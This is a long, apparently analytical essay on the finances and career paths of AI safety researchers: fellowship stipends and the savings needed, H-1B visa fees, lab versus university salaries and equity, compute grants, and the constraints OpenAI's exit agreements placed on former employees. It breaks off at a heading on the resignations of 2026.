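The first person is a graduate who lives with parents in the San Francisco Bay Area and spends $1,000 a month. The second has the same qualifications but rents, and spends $3,000 a month except during the fellowship, when MATS provides a room. The third is an engineer with two children, whose share of the household's costs is $7,000 a month, including health insurance. *Applying to MATS* describes a private room in Berkeley, but this saves the engineer nothing because the family stays at home and the mortgage continues. The family also needs $4,000 of extra childcare while the engineer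 is away.

The dates and the stipend come from MATS. The living costs and the four-month wait are assumptions, and readers can substitute their own. The figures exclude tax.

| | Graduate with parents | Graduate who rents | Engineer with children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study and selection, 4.5 months | −$4,500 | −$13,500 | −$31,500 |
| Costs during the fellowship | −$2,750 | −$2,750 | −$23,250 |
| Stipend | +$19,200 | +$19,200 | +$19,200 |
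| Wait for a post, 4 months | −$4,000 | −$12,000 | −$28,000 |
| Balance at the end | +$7,950 | −$9,050 | −$63,550 |
| Savings needed at the start | $4,500 | $13,500 | $63,550 |

Each person needs enough savings to cover the most they are out of pocket at any point, which for both graduates is just before the stipend begins. The graduate with parents nearby needs $4,500, which the parents might lend, and ends up with more money than at the start. The renter needs $13,500. The two graduates are equally able, so the extra $9,000 is a fair measure of what free housing in the right place is worth.

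The engineer needs about nine months of household expenses, because the stipend nearly covers the family's ordinary costs during the 12 weeks but leaves nothing for the eight and a half months before and after.

Lost salary is a separate calculation. If the engineer could have earned $200,000 a year and each graduate $80,000, eleven and a quarter months on this route would cost the engineer about $168,000 in lost pay and each graduate about $56,000, after subtracting the stipend. Adding these sums to the living costs would be a mistake, because people have living costs whether or not they are working. Lost salary measures how much poorer the choice leaves someone, while the savings needed determine whether they can afford it.

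### How the plan changes the runway

The engineer would need $32,050 in savings instead of $63,550 if they kept their job and studied in the evenings until MATS sent its offers. Offers go out in early to mid-November, about nine weeks before the fellowship starts, which is enough time for most people to give notice. Evening study is easier for someone without small children, and it may leave the engineer less prepared for the fellowship than four months of full-time study would.

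A contract extension would help even more. MATS gave over 80% of its fellows another 6 to 12 months. At the rate announced for autumn 2026, the stipend during an extension is $7,680 a month. The *Frequently asked questions* gives a figure of about 80%, but only counts fellows who apply for an extension. An engineer who kept the old job until January, got a six-month extension and found a new job before it ended would need only about $4,000 in savings.

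But the engineer has to resign before knowing whether the extension will be granted. About one applicant in five doesn't get it, and a parent with a mortgage would be reckless to count on it, so the prudent figure is still $32,050.

Rejection is the other risk. Many programmes accept only a few percent of applicants, so most won't get a fellowship at the first attempt. Since MATS now runs three cohorts a year, waiting for the next one adds about four months. That would cost the graduate at home $4,000 and the engineer $28,000, unless the engineer still had a job. Someone who has already resigned may have to give up after one rejection, while the graduate can afford to apply three or four times. Over several rounds, this would favour people with low living costs even if selection were fair.

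Fellows can sometimes reduce their hours, but they lose pay in proportion. MATS allows exceptionally strong candidates with other serious responsibilities to work 20 hours a week, which would halve the stipend to $9,600. A parent who needs this option for childcare would have to cover more of the household's costs from savings.

### Immigration as a cost

For a researcher in a country where $600 a month is enough to live on, $19,200 would last 32 months. They would need only $2,700 for the study period, although that could still be several months' local pay. Once they are admitted, the stipend is generous, and the main obstacle becomes getting permission to enter the country.

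MATS supplies J-1 visas, which are for educational and cultural exchange, to foreigners who come to Berkeley. It tells applicants who can't get an American visa that they can probably work from the London office, but it offers no visa support there, so this helps only people who are already allowed to be in Britain. LASR supports visas for London through Britain's Government Authorised Exchange scheme. Anthropic requires fellows to already have permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, so the highest stipend is closed to most people in poorer countries.

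Fellows who need a J-1 visa also can't take the part-time option in Berkeley, even if they have children to look after. When the programme ends, they normally have to leave or find another basis for staying. Those who leave then wait for a job far from the people who could recommend them. American law makes some J-1 holders spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers.

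An employer has to apply for the H-1B, and the cost has been in dispute since September 2025, when President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for workers outside the country. A federal court in Massachusetts struck down the fee in June 2026, holding that it was a tax the president had no power to impose. An appeals court refused to reinstate it in July (National Law Review, *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds*, 2026). Trump nevertheless extended the fee in September until 21 September 2027, and a judge in California blocked it again at the end of that month.

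By late October the immigration service had begun approving some petitions without the fee, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee* (2026). The government has appealed both rulings, and a court in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025. An employer can therefore hire from abroad without paying the fee for now, but can't be sure of avoiding it for someone starting next summer.

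The government is also trying to introduce a different fee by another legal route. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), a proposal published in August, would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit of 85,000 new H-1B visas. It would exempt universities and some non-profit and government research organisations, because their petitions don't count towards the limit, as National Law Review's *DHS Proposes $103,265 Fee for Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2026) explains. The $100,000 fee has no such exemption, but it doesn't apply to people who change their status while in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026).

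The table shows which employers would normally have to pay each fee if it were in force.

| Person hired | $100,000 fee, blocked by courts | $103,265 fee, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign graduate already in the US, by an AI company | No | Yes |
| Researcher abroad, by an AI company | Yes | Yes |
| Researcher abroad, by a university | Yes | No |
| Current H-1B holder in the US, moving between AI companies | No | No |

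Small safety organisations should check whether they qualify for the research exemption, since being a non-profit isn't enough. If one doesn't qualify, the proposed fee would roughly double the first-year cost of a junior researcher on $100,000. The employer pays the fee, but it also hurts the candidate, because an organisation choosing between two similar people will tend to hire the one who costs half as much. A large AI company could afford the fee much more easily.

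The exemption could also make it harder for people to leave universities. Someone who joins a university without being counted towards the annual H-1B limit would normally have to enter the H-1B lottery to move to an AI company, and the company would owe the new fee.

Employers paid the $100,000 H-1B fee on more than 700 petitions in its first year, according to White House figures in NDTV Profit's *Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Rule Until 2027* (2026). That is very few compared with 85,000 new visas a year, but it doesn't measure how many hires the fee prevented. Many new H-1B workers were already in the country and exempt, and an employer who gave up on a foreign candidate would have filed no petition.

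A grant to an individual usually comes without a visa sponsor, so the recipient can spend the money only where they already have the right to live and do the work. MATS can bring people to Berkeley because it operates as an educational seminar. A donor who wants to fund a researcher from abroad will often have to pay a university or non-profit to host them, and the host will want some say over the project.

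### Knowing the right people in the right cities

Moving to Berkeley or London also helps a newcomer meet people who work in AI safety. LASR's fellows work in the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office shared by Apollo Research, Pivotal and several other safety organisations. Many fellows have continued working with their supervisors after the programme. MATS strongly encourages fellows to come in person because so much of the benefit comes from daily contact with others in the field. Employers rely heavily on references from people they trust, so the contacts made over a few months may help a fellow's career as much as the research does.

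LASR reports that 90% of its former fellows went on to work in AI safety or security. This doesn't show that working in its office led to those jobs, since LASR selected people who were already close to employable. Comparing remote and in-person fellows with similar applications would be more informative, unless the remote fellows had stayed home because of commitments that also limited which jobs they could take.

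Transformer reports that Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, found it much easier to consider someone he already knew, because otherwise he had to vet "literally a random person from the internet". His preference was sensible, since checking a stranger takes hours that a small team may not have, and a bad choice could waste months. But the stranger may be just as good, and has to spend time and money becoming known before anyone can discover that.

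Transformer found that researchers in the Bay Area and London often live with, date and spend their free time with colleagues. A newcomer with children or a job elsewhere can attend seminars, but will probably miss the social events where people mention vacancies.

Established academics face a different obstacle, which is suspicion from their peers. Two university researchers told Transformer that academics had long been wary of the field. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability, compared the suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". The AI professor David Krueger said most academics had dismissed alignment as very fringe until quite recently. When he asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at ordinary machine-learning conferences, one reason they gave was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with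 them.

AI safety employers and universities reward different work. Safety researchers often publish first on LessWrong, an online forum, and a post there can help a newcomer get noticed by employers in the field. It will do little for an academic who needs journal or conference papers to get tenure. Someone who wants to keep both careers open has to write for both audiences, which is hardest for people with the least spare time.

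Transformer's account rests on interviews, so we can't tell how common the suspicion is. The suspicion may also be fading, since Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" and says universities have plenty of students who want to study it. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the article is unlikely to have exaggerated the field's insularity to please its backer.

### Family background in other sciences

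There are no good figures on how many AI safety researchers grew up in wealthy families, but economists and sociologists have studied the same question about related careers.

In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked American patent records to tax records to follow 1.2 million inventors and, for many of them, identify their parents' income. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income. Differences in early maths scores explained less than a third of the gap.

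Bell and colleagues also found that children who moved to an area with a lot of innovation were more likely to become inventors, and the younger they were when they moved, the larger the effect. They tended to patent in the same technologies as the adults around them. Better schools alone would hardly explain why a child in one city grows up to patent medical devices and a similar child elsewhere patents software.

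Allison Morgan and colleagues surveyed 7,204 professors in eight disciplines at American universities for *Socioeconomic roots of academic faculty* (2022). The professors had grown up in households with a median income about 24% above the general public's, and they were up to 25 times as likely to have a parent with a PhD. The share of professors with such a parent had barely changed in 50 years, and it was nearly twice as high at the most prestigious universities.

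The factor of 25 is less dramatic than it sounds, because few people in the general population have a parent with a PhD. Still, the gap in parents' education is far larger than the gap in their income. This suggests professors' children benefit a lot from knowing how an academic career works, and perhaps less from being able to live on their parents' money.

Both studies' findings probably apply in part to AI safety. About half or more of the respondents in the two surveys of the field worked at universities, and most new researchers still need contacts and need to understand unwritten rules. But the fellowship route takes months, whereas becoming a professor can take more than a decade on modest pay, so family money may matter less there. Patents also differ from safety papers, and both studies cover people working in America, while the field recruits internationally.

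If exposure in childhood matters as much as Bell and colleagues found, a stipend at 25 arrives too late for many people who never considered research. It could still help someone who has already chosen the field and can't pay the rent.

### Whether stipends and remote courses have removed the barrier

People who run training programmes can reasonably reply that entry has never been cheaper. Fellowships that once paid little now pay a decent wage, and anyone with an internet connection can take a part-time introductory course without moving or quitting their job. This is right for the graduate living with parents, who ends the fellowship with a surplus and could cut the initial $4,500 to almost nothing by working part-time while studying.

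Raising the stipend from $15,000 to $19,200 for 12 weeks did much less for the engineer, cutting the savings needed from $67,750 to $63,550, or about 6%. Keeping a job while studying saved $31,500, more than seven times as much. Remote courses help by making evening study easier, but they don't shorten the wait for a post. A course certificate is also a poor substitute for a mentor whom employers trust.

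The later stages are still mostly in person. LASR is full-time in London. MATS considers remote work case by case, depending mainly on the mentor, and mentions family obligations as a reason to allow it. Fellows can also spend the extension at home if their mentor agrees. An engineer who did both the main program and the extension from home would avoid the extra childcare and perhaps keep more of a normal family life, but would make fewer contacts.

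Funding the gaps in pay would help more than raising stipends again. BlueDot's career transition grants, which average about $59,500, would cover nearly all of the engineer's shortfall, but a grant would remove the risk only if the engineer won it before resigning. A smaller commitment might work almost as well, such as MATS guaranteeing every fellow four months' pay at the extension rate while they looked for a post. This would cost up to $30,720 per person. For an engineer who kept the old job until January, it would cut the savings needed from $32,050 to about $4,000.

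Programmes can easily use the recent stipend increases to measure whether low pay keeps people out. LASR raised its stipend by 36% between two rounds without changing the programme's length or city. If the new stipend made the programme affordable to more people, the share of applicants with children or without family support should have risen, especially among those who passed the skills assessment. To check this, LASR would need to know applicants' circumstances in both rounds and allow for anything else that changed, such as where it advertised.

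## Comparing pay and resources across employers

Researchers who complete a fellowship may find employers offering very different pay for much the same work. In March, King's College London (2026) advertised a post on detecting deception or power-seeking in a language model by monitoring its internal activity. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* post, which closed to applicants in June, was on a team that uses some of the same techniques to find misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science - London* involves experiments on how alignment fails and how to keep powerful models under control.

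All three jobs are in London. King's offered £45,031 to £63,350 a year, the institute expected to pay £85,000 to £95,000 (or up to £115,000 for an exceptional candidate), and Anthropic offered £260,000 to £370,000. King's asked for a candidate who had a PhD or was about to finish one, while Anthropic asked for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience.

### Advertised salaries

In the San Francisco Bay Area, the pay gap between a company and a non-profit can be much smaller. The pay ranges for Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* overlap almost entirely with the range for *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. The table also includes a second safety job at OpenAI, a job in AI verification and governance at the Oxford Martin School, and an AI safety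 research assistant job at the University of Oxford.

| Employer | Advertised salary | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, San Francisco | $350,000–$500,000 | Shares |
| OpenAI, alignment | $250,000–$445,000 | Shares |
| OpenAI, agent safety | $380,000–$500,000 | Shares |
| METR, Berkeley | $286,000–$503,000 | No shares mentioned |
| Anthropic, London | £260,000–£370,000 | Shares |
| AI Security Institute, all levels | £65,000–£145,000 | Pension contribution of 28.97% of base pay |
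| King's College London | £45,031–£63,350 | Ends October 2027 |
| Oxford Martin School | £50,067–£59,396 | Two years |
| University of Oxford, research assistant | £35,681–£39,424 | Salary includes a £1,730 Oxford weighting |

METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its careers page, and a March listing for a research post there offered exceptional people "much higher" pay than the stated range. A non-profit can evidently pay salaries like a company's if its donors agree. The Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs grant rounds, offers its engineers $250,000 to $350,000, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. METR also expects it can sponsor H-1B visas outside the annual limit, which would spare it the proposed $103,265 fee.

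The British government uses a "technical allowance" to pay above its own pay scales at the AI Security Institute. At the level where the institute expected to hire, base pay is £44,195, and the allowance of £40,805 to £50,805 roughly doubles it. The pension contribution applies only to base pay, so it is worth about £12,800 a year.

Universities are less able to do this. An Open Philanthropy grant pays for the King's post, but the salary follows the university's grades. A larger grant might have paid for a second researcher or a longer contract without raising anybody's pay. University pay is low even compared with training stipends. LASR Labs will pay its fellows £1,154 a week in early 2027. That is more than the midpoint of the King's range (£1,042 a week) and about 50% more than the most the Oxford assistant could earn. A fellow who goes on to a university may take a pay cut.

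Advertised ranges are only a rough guide to what a particular person would earn. Anthropic's June listing, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), gives a single figure of $350,000 for San Francisco. The company was hiring only "opportunistically" for alignment research in London and warned that applicants might not hear back. Most people who take the job at King's have probably not turned down an offer of £260,000.

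### Four years with and without shares

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI advertises how many shares a recruit receives. To include shares, this comparison assumes that Anthropic pays a recruit the bottom of its salary range and adds shares worth half that salary for each of four years, valued at the price when it grants them. It also assumes that the recruit stays long enough to own them all. The recruit would then receive a salary of £260,000 a year and a total of £520,000 in shares in London, or $350,000 a year and a total of $700,000 in shares in San Francisco.

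Anthropic's share price rose from $25.91 in its February 2026 funding round to $83 at its stock-market listing in November, or 3.2 times. The table uses this as the high case. It shows how much more Anthropic would pay over four years than each alternative, before tax and without pay rises or pensions. For the AI Security Institute, the calculation is:

- salary alone: 4 × (£260,000 − £90,000) = £680,000
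- with shares at the grant price: £680,000 + £520,000 = £1,200,000
- with shares at 3.2 times the grant price: £680,000 + 3.2 × £520,000 = £2,344,000

| Alternative to Anthropic | Shares worth nothing | Shares at grant price | Shares at 3.2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, £90,000 a year | £680,000 | £1,200,000 | £2,344,000 |
| King's, £54,190 a year | £823,000 | £1,343,000 | £2,487,000 |
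| METR, $286,000 a year | $256,000 | $956,000 | $2,496,000 |

A researcher who chooses the institute gives up £680,000 even if Anthropic's shares become worthless. A researcher who chooses METR would then give up much less, because shares make up nearly three quarters of Anthropic's pay advantage over METR at the grant price and about 90% of it in the high case. If METR paid this person $350,000, which is well within its range, the shares would be the only difference in pay.

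The high case applies to somebody who joined at the February price. A recruit whose shares were priced at $83 would need Anthropic's value to rise from about $1.5 trillion to about $4.8 trillion for the same result. If the price fell back to $25.91, the San Francisco recruit's $700,000 of shares would be worth about $219,000. The King's row also assumes a contract renewal after October 2027, which nobody has promised.

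Living standards differ less than these sums suggest, since a second million usually matters less than the first. The people concerned may not feel that way. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, says in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) that even clients with a lot of company stock often ask what would happen if their luck changed.

High pay can also fund other people's research. If the London recruit donated the £520,000 of shares and Anthropic matched the gift one for one, the resulting £1.04 million would pay nearly three people the institute's £90,000 salary for four years. A recruit who planned to do this would be right to count only the shares they expected to give away as part of the job's benefit to the field.

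### How much pay researchers give up for freedom

Some researchers accept less money for a job that lets them choose their questions and publish their results. The AI Security Institute advertises "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure". Anthropic, by contrast, describes its researchers as one team working on a few large projects, and seeks people who prefer collaboration to long solo efforts.

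In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern tried to measure how much salary scientists give up for research freedom. He asked biologists finishing postdoctoral posts about all their job offers and compared the offers made to the same person. Employers that let a scientist publish and take part in wider research tended to offer that scientist less money, a discount usually quoted as a fifth to a quarter of salary. The discount appeared only when Stern compared offers to the same person. Comparing salaries across different scientists can hide it, because the ablest may get both higher pay and more freedom.

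Stern's comparison can include only people with several offers, who are likely to be unusually employable. Jobs that allow publishing may also have other advantages, such as better colleagues or more secure contracts, and part of the discount could reflect those. In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach disputed how widely Stern's finding applies. They asked American doctoral students in science and engineering how much extra pay they would want to give up publishing. The answers varied greatly, and many students would have given it up for little or nothing. The students' choices were hypothetical, while Stern's biologists had real offers, but the two results are compatible if the people who care most about publishing seek out jobs that allow it.

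Even if Stern's discount applied fully to AI safety, it would explain only part of the gap in London. Taking 25% off £260,000 leaves £195,000, more than twice what the institute expected to pay. Someone who chose the institute when they could have had either job took a salary 65% lower. They must have had a reason besides freedom to publish, perhaps public service or distrust of AI companies.

Fellowship programmes could repeat Stern's study cheaply by asking former fellows for every job offer they received, including those they declined. The answers would show whether people prefer non-profits and universities or just end up there.

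### Whether companies draw people out of public work

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier (2026) argue that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern AI if professors and students keep leaving universities for AI companies. They call the place where this knowledge collects the "Silicon Tower". Staff there use models months ahead of those available to the public, and at OpenAI, agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for each day of human labour. Friends and colleagues have left Stanford and the University of Texas, where Chandar and Frazier work.

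AI researchers began moving into industry long before the present boom. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a study by economists that linked publication records to American census data on jobs and earnings, followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Over the same period, earnings at the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in 2015 dollars, while those in academia rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. Moves out of universities sped up around 2017, mostly among young researchers joining large, old firms.

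According to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, researchers who left academia permanently earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within it, but published 65% fewer papers a year. Their patents rose by 530%, though from a low base, since the chance of patenting at all rose by only six percentage points.

These figures cover AI research in general and stop in 2019, so they can't show what happens to alignment researchers today. Employers also may not be the only cause of the fall in publishing, because people who are tired of writing papers have more reason to leave a university. Companies do publish safety research, and OpenAI lists producing publishable results among the duties of its alignment job. Still, the average fall is so large that a funder should not assume an academic who joins a company will keep sharing as much with outsiders.

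The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* describes work by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who found that 211 AI faculty left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 left to found start-ups. If each would otherwise have supervised five doctoral students, the universities lost places for about 70 students with each year's departures.

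Some moves to AI companies may be temporary. Four academics who joined them, including the economist Anton Korinek and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, were on leave from their universities in July 2026, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. They may return with knowledge they could not have gained on campus, or they may stay at the companies for the pay. Some people also leave AI companies for jobs with much lower salaries. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that their colleagues will include former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

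Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026) argues that universities should not join a bidding war and should compete on their public mission. The cost supports the advice against a bidding war. Raising 100 London postdocs from the King's midpoint to £90,000 would cost about £3.6 million a year, while matching the bottom of Anthropic's range would cost about £20.6 million. But a public mission doesn't cover researchers' living costs. Competing with the AI Security Institute on pay looks much more achievable than competing with Anthropic, and might keep some researchers who would have liked to stay.

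### Computing power and unreleased models

The main argument for joining a company is that it has the models that matter and the computing power to study them. A researcher at OpenAI who finds a better way to get a model to report its mistakes can use it to train models the company deploys, while a professor with the same idea has to publish it and hope OpenAI notices. Anthropic likewise expects its alignment researchers to run experiments that inform its policy on when a model is safe enough to release.

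Some jobs outside AI companies may offer better access than jobs inside them for comparing companies or checking their claims. The AI Security Institute gives its staff access to several companies' models before release, and to records of the models' reasoning from more than one company. An Anthropic employee would normally see only Anthropic's. The institute's researchers also review companies' safety claims before the companies decide whether to deploy a model. METR has used companies' internal information about training in its evaluations. However, this outside access depends on companies continuing to grant it, while an employee doesn't have to renegotiate access for each new model.

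How much the employer matters depends on the research question. A researcher studying whether safety training survives when somebody later retrains a model needs a model they can alter freely, and can use many of the open-weight models that anyone can download. A researcher studying whether a company's next model hides its intentions from testers needs access to that particular model. More computing power helps with the first kind of study but doesn't provide the access needed for the second.

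Outside donors have begun to supply computing power on a large scale. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Nvidia says it will provide $50 million a year for five years. Most will go to the wider British safety community, with a share for Imperial College London and two new laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* notes that Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so few of its researchers could get such resources from a local employer.

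MATS offers its technical fellows up to $16,000 of computing a month, or $192,000 over a year. At that rate, $50 million would supply about 260 researchers:

$50,000,000 ÷ $192,000 = 260

This is a generous amount for British universities, but it doesn't cover salaries. A King's postdoc could receive computing worth more than twice their pay and still have a contract that ends next October. *NVIDIA-Aktie höher* reports that Nvidia has yet to agree which British cloud companies will provide the computing and on what commercial terms, and that it expects researchers to use some Nvidia software. The yearly sum equals a little over an hour of Nvidia's recent revenue, so the company could easily afford to renew it.

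Smaller credits help with narrower projects. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 of credit on Tinker, the company's service for adapting models. Suggested topics include safeguards that survive retraining, early signs that a model is gaming its reward, and ways to filter dangerous material from training data. The credits suit an academic or independent researcher who already has a salary and knows what to test. They are much less useful to someone who still needs a supervisor, or whose question concerns a model that only its developer can inspect.

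### Whether safety work speeds up AI development

People wary of company safety teams worry that these teams' work helps build more powerful AI. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop the method, but it also made chatbots much more useful and therefore easier to sell.

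The alignment team at OpenAI studies how to make models understand what users want, follow instructions and report failures honestly. Customers would pay for all of these, so a company has commercial reasons to fund the research even apart from safety. The work is still useful for safety, since a model that hides its failures is dangerous and a safety method that makes a product worse may never be deployed. But a researcher who wants to do work that would not otherwise happen might do more good on a problem that customers can't see, such as whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it.

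The concern also applies to work done outside companies, because anyone can use a published technique, including companies that care little about safety. According to Nvidia, some of its donation will support SOFAIR, which is exploring new designs for AI systems and easier ways to build them. Part of a gift for safety may therefore also pay for general progress in AI.

People, like methods, can move from safety research to general AI development, because an alignment post requires skills that teams building new models also need, such as running large experiments and training language models. Training programmes funded by safety donors may therefore supply recruits for general AI development. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* (2026) advertised £260,000 to £630,000 for a London post developing the next generation of models. The bottom of the range is the same as for alignment,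 but the top is 70% higher. The range may simply cover more senior people. If it doesn't, an experienced alignment researcher could earn much more by changing teams at the same employer.

MATS reports that 80% of its earlier fellows work in AI safety, which suggests that most don't move to general AI development, at least at first. The figure would be more informative if it separated people on safety teams from those who do other work at companies with safety teams. Following the same fellows for five years would show how many move later.

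### Research start-ups as another competitor

Safety organisations and universities also compete with new research companies, often called neolabs. The Economist counted 29 that were founded over two years and together raised $23 billion (cited in Singh (2026), *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). That sum is about 40 times what the private funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s table gave in 2025. Fewer than 35% of the neolabs had released a commercial product, so a researcher could join one and spend years on long-term questions with little pressure to sell anything.

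Some of the 29 recruit directly for safety work. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, has reportedly raised $8 billion and aims to build a safe AI that surpasses human abilities. It also intends to advance AI capabilities along the way, so people who worry that safety work speeds up AI would object to joining it for the same reason they would object to joining OpenAI. Conjecture, a smaller start-up, has worked on limiting what AI systems can do and making them reason in ways people can follow, which is closer to what people usually mean by safety research. Not all 29 should be counted as safety employers, but they all want people who can run experiments on large models.

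Shares in such companies are riskier than Anthropic's, which employees will be able to sell on a stock exchange. Suppose a start-up offers £520,000 of shares that have a one-in-four chance of rising fivefold and otherwise become worthless. Their average value is £650,000, more than Anthropic's shares at the grant price, but three times out of four the researcher gets nothing from them.

Well-funded start-ups have still lost staff. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had raised about $2 billion when several of its researchers left within a few days in January 2026, at least one of them for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) saw the departures as a sign of how hard it is for new laboratories to compete with established ones. If a company with $2 billion can't keep its researchers, a non-profit with a few million will struggle to keep anyone a larger employer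 wants.

Frequent moves also damage the research. Axios points out that research depends on trust, accumulated knowledge and teams that stay together. The loss is greatest for small organisations. If a team has two supervisors who each guide two juniors and one supervisor leaves, half the juniors need a new supervisor, and paying them more would not replace the guidance they lost.

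## Judging how free employees are to leave and to speak

American AI companies can't stop a researcher from resigning, and British ones can only insist on a notice period. But a company can make it expensive to leave, restrict where a former employee works next, and limit what they say in public. These constraints depend on when someone joined, where they work and whether they need a visa, so two colleagues on the same team may not be equally free to leave or speak.

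### Shares an employee doesn't own yet

AI companies usually vest a recruit's shares over about four years. Under a common arrangement, the employee gets no shares until the first anniversary, then a quarter of them, and then another forty-eighth of the total each month. This is lawful almost everywhere because the employee agrees to it before starting.

The San Francisco recruit in the last section's comparison had a grant of $700,000. If the share price stays the same, leaving has these effects:

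| Leaves after | Keeps | Loses | Would gain by staying two more months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | $0 | $700,000 | $175,000 |
| 26 months | $379,000 (26/48) | $321,000 (22/48) | $29,000 |

Most of the shares an employee loses by leaving were pay for future work, so the losses are smaller than they look. For an employee who leaves at 10 months, only $146,000 of the $700,000 is for time already worked (10/48). An employee who leaves at 26 months keeps everything earned so far.

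The last column is a better guide to how hard it is to resign on a given day. Each extra month is worth $87,500 just before the first anniversary and about $14,600 afterwards. The first-year rule is therefore a strong reason to stay, but only for a few months, and a worried employee can wait until the anniversary to resign.

A rising share price gives the recruit a longer-lasting reason to stay. If the price has risen 3.2-fold by month 26, as Anthropic's did between February and November 2026, the unvested shares are worth about $1.03 million and vest at $46,700 a month, more than the recruit's monthly salary of $29,200. A new employer would have to offer a much larger grant to match that.

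Companies can shorten or abolish the initial wait before employees' equity starts to vest. The wait at Anthropic is six months, according to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September. OpenAI abolished its six-month wait for new staff in December 2025 so that they would take more risks without fearing dismissal before they owned any equity.

### Other ties and where they are lawful

Even vested shares may be hard to sell. Employees of a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale, and the company decides who may take part. In 2024 OpenAI's documents allowed it to exclude former employees, so a critic who had left could own shares worth millions and be unable to sell them. After press reports, OpenAI promised to treat current and former staff alike.

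A non-disparagement agreement forbids even true criticism based on public information. American companies can generally ask for one in return for something extra, such as severance pay, but they can't use it to block reports to regulators. California also restricts agreements that stop people from discussing harassment or other unlawful conduct at work.

Confidentiality agreements have a better justification, since a leaked model design could help competitors or criminals. They usually continue after the job ends. A 2016 federal law lets employees disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or safety non-profits, or dangers that break no law. Former employees can therefore tell the public that they are worried, but often can't describe the test result that worried them.

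Non-compete clauses stop people from joining a rival for a fixed time. California, where most of the large AI companies are based, refuses to enforce them against ordinary employees. British courts enforce them if they go no further than necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them on some staff in Britain for up to a year, with full pay. British employers can also put employees on garden leave, a notice period in which they are paid but stay away from the office.

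A year of paid leave under a noncompete clause causes little financial hardship, but a researcher who spends a year out of AI returns with knowledge that is several generations of models out of date. These clauses mainly restrict moves to competitors, so a DeepMind researcher could probably move to a university. Whether they could join a safety start-up would depend on the clause's wording.

Dismissal also threatens some foreign employees' right to stay in the United States. Someone on an H-1B visa has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. An American colleague with the same shares therefore risks less by quitting or speaking out.

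### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Those who refused could lose their vested shares, which they already owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the shares he risked at nearly $2 million.

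Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He also said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature. The following week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and Kokotajlo kept his. It also released former employees from the non-disparagement terms unless the obligation was mutual.

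Even if OpenAI never took anyone's shares, the threat of losing them could still keep people quiet. Nobody knows how many people it silenced, partly because the agreement also barred them from mentioning it.

Less than two weeks after OpenAI backed down, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that whistleblower laws mostly covered illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was still legal. They asked companies to give up agreements that bar risk-related criticism, create anonymous ways to report concerns, and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

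All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. They feared reprisals, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

Criticism of OpenAI increased after it dropped a restrictive contract term, but this is weak evidence that the term had kept people quiet. OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up the same month, which gave people a new reason to complain, and Kokotajlo had spoken out before the company changed its policy.

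### The resignations of 2026

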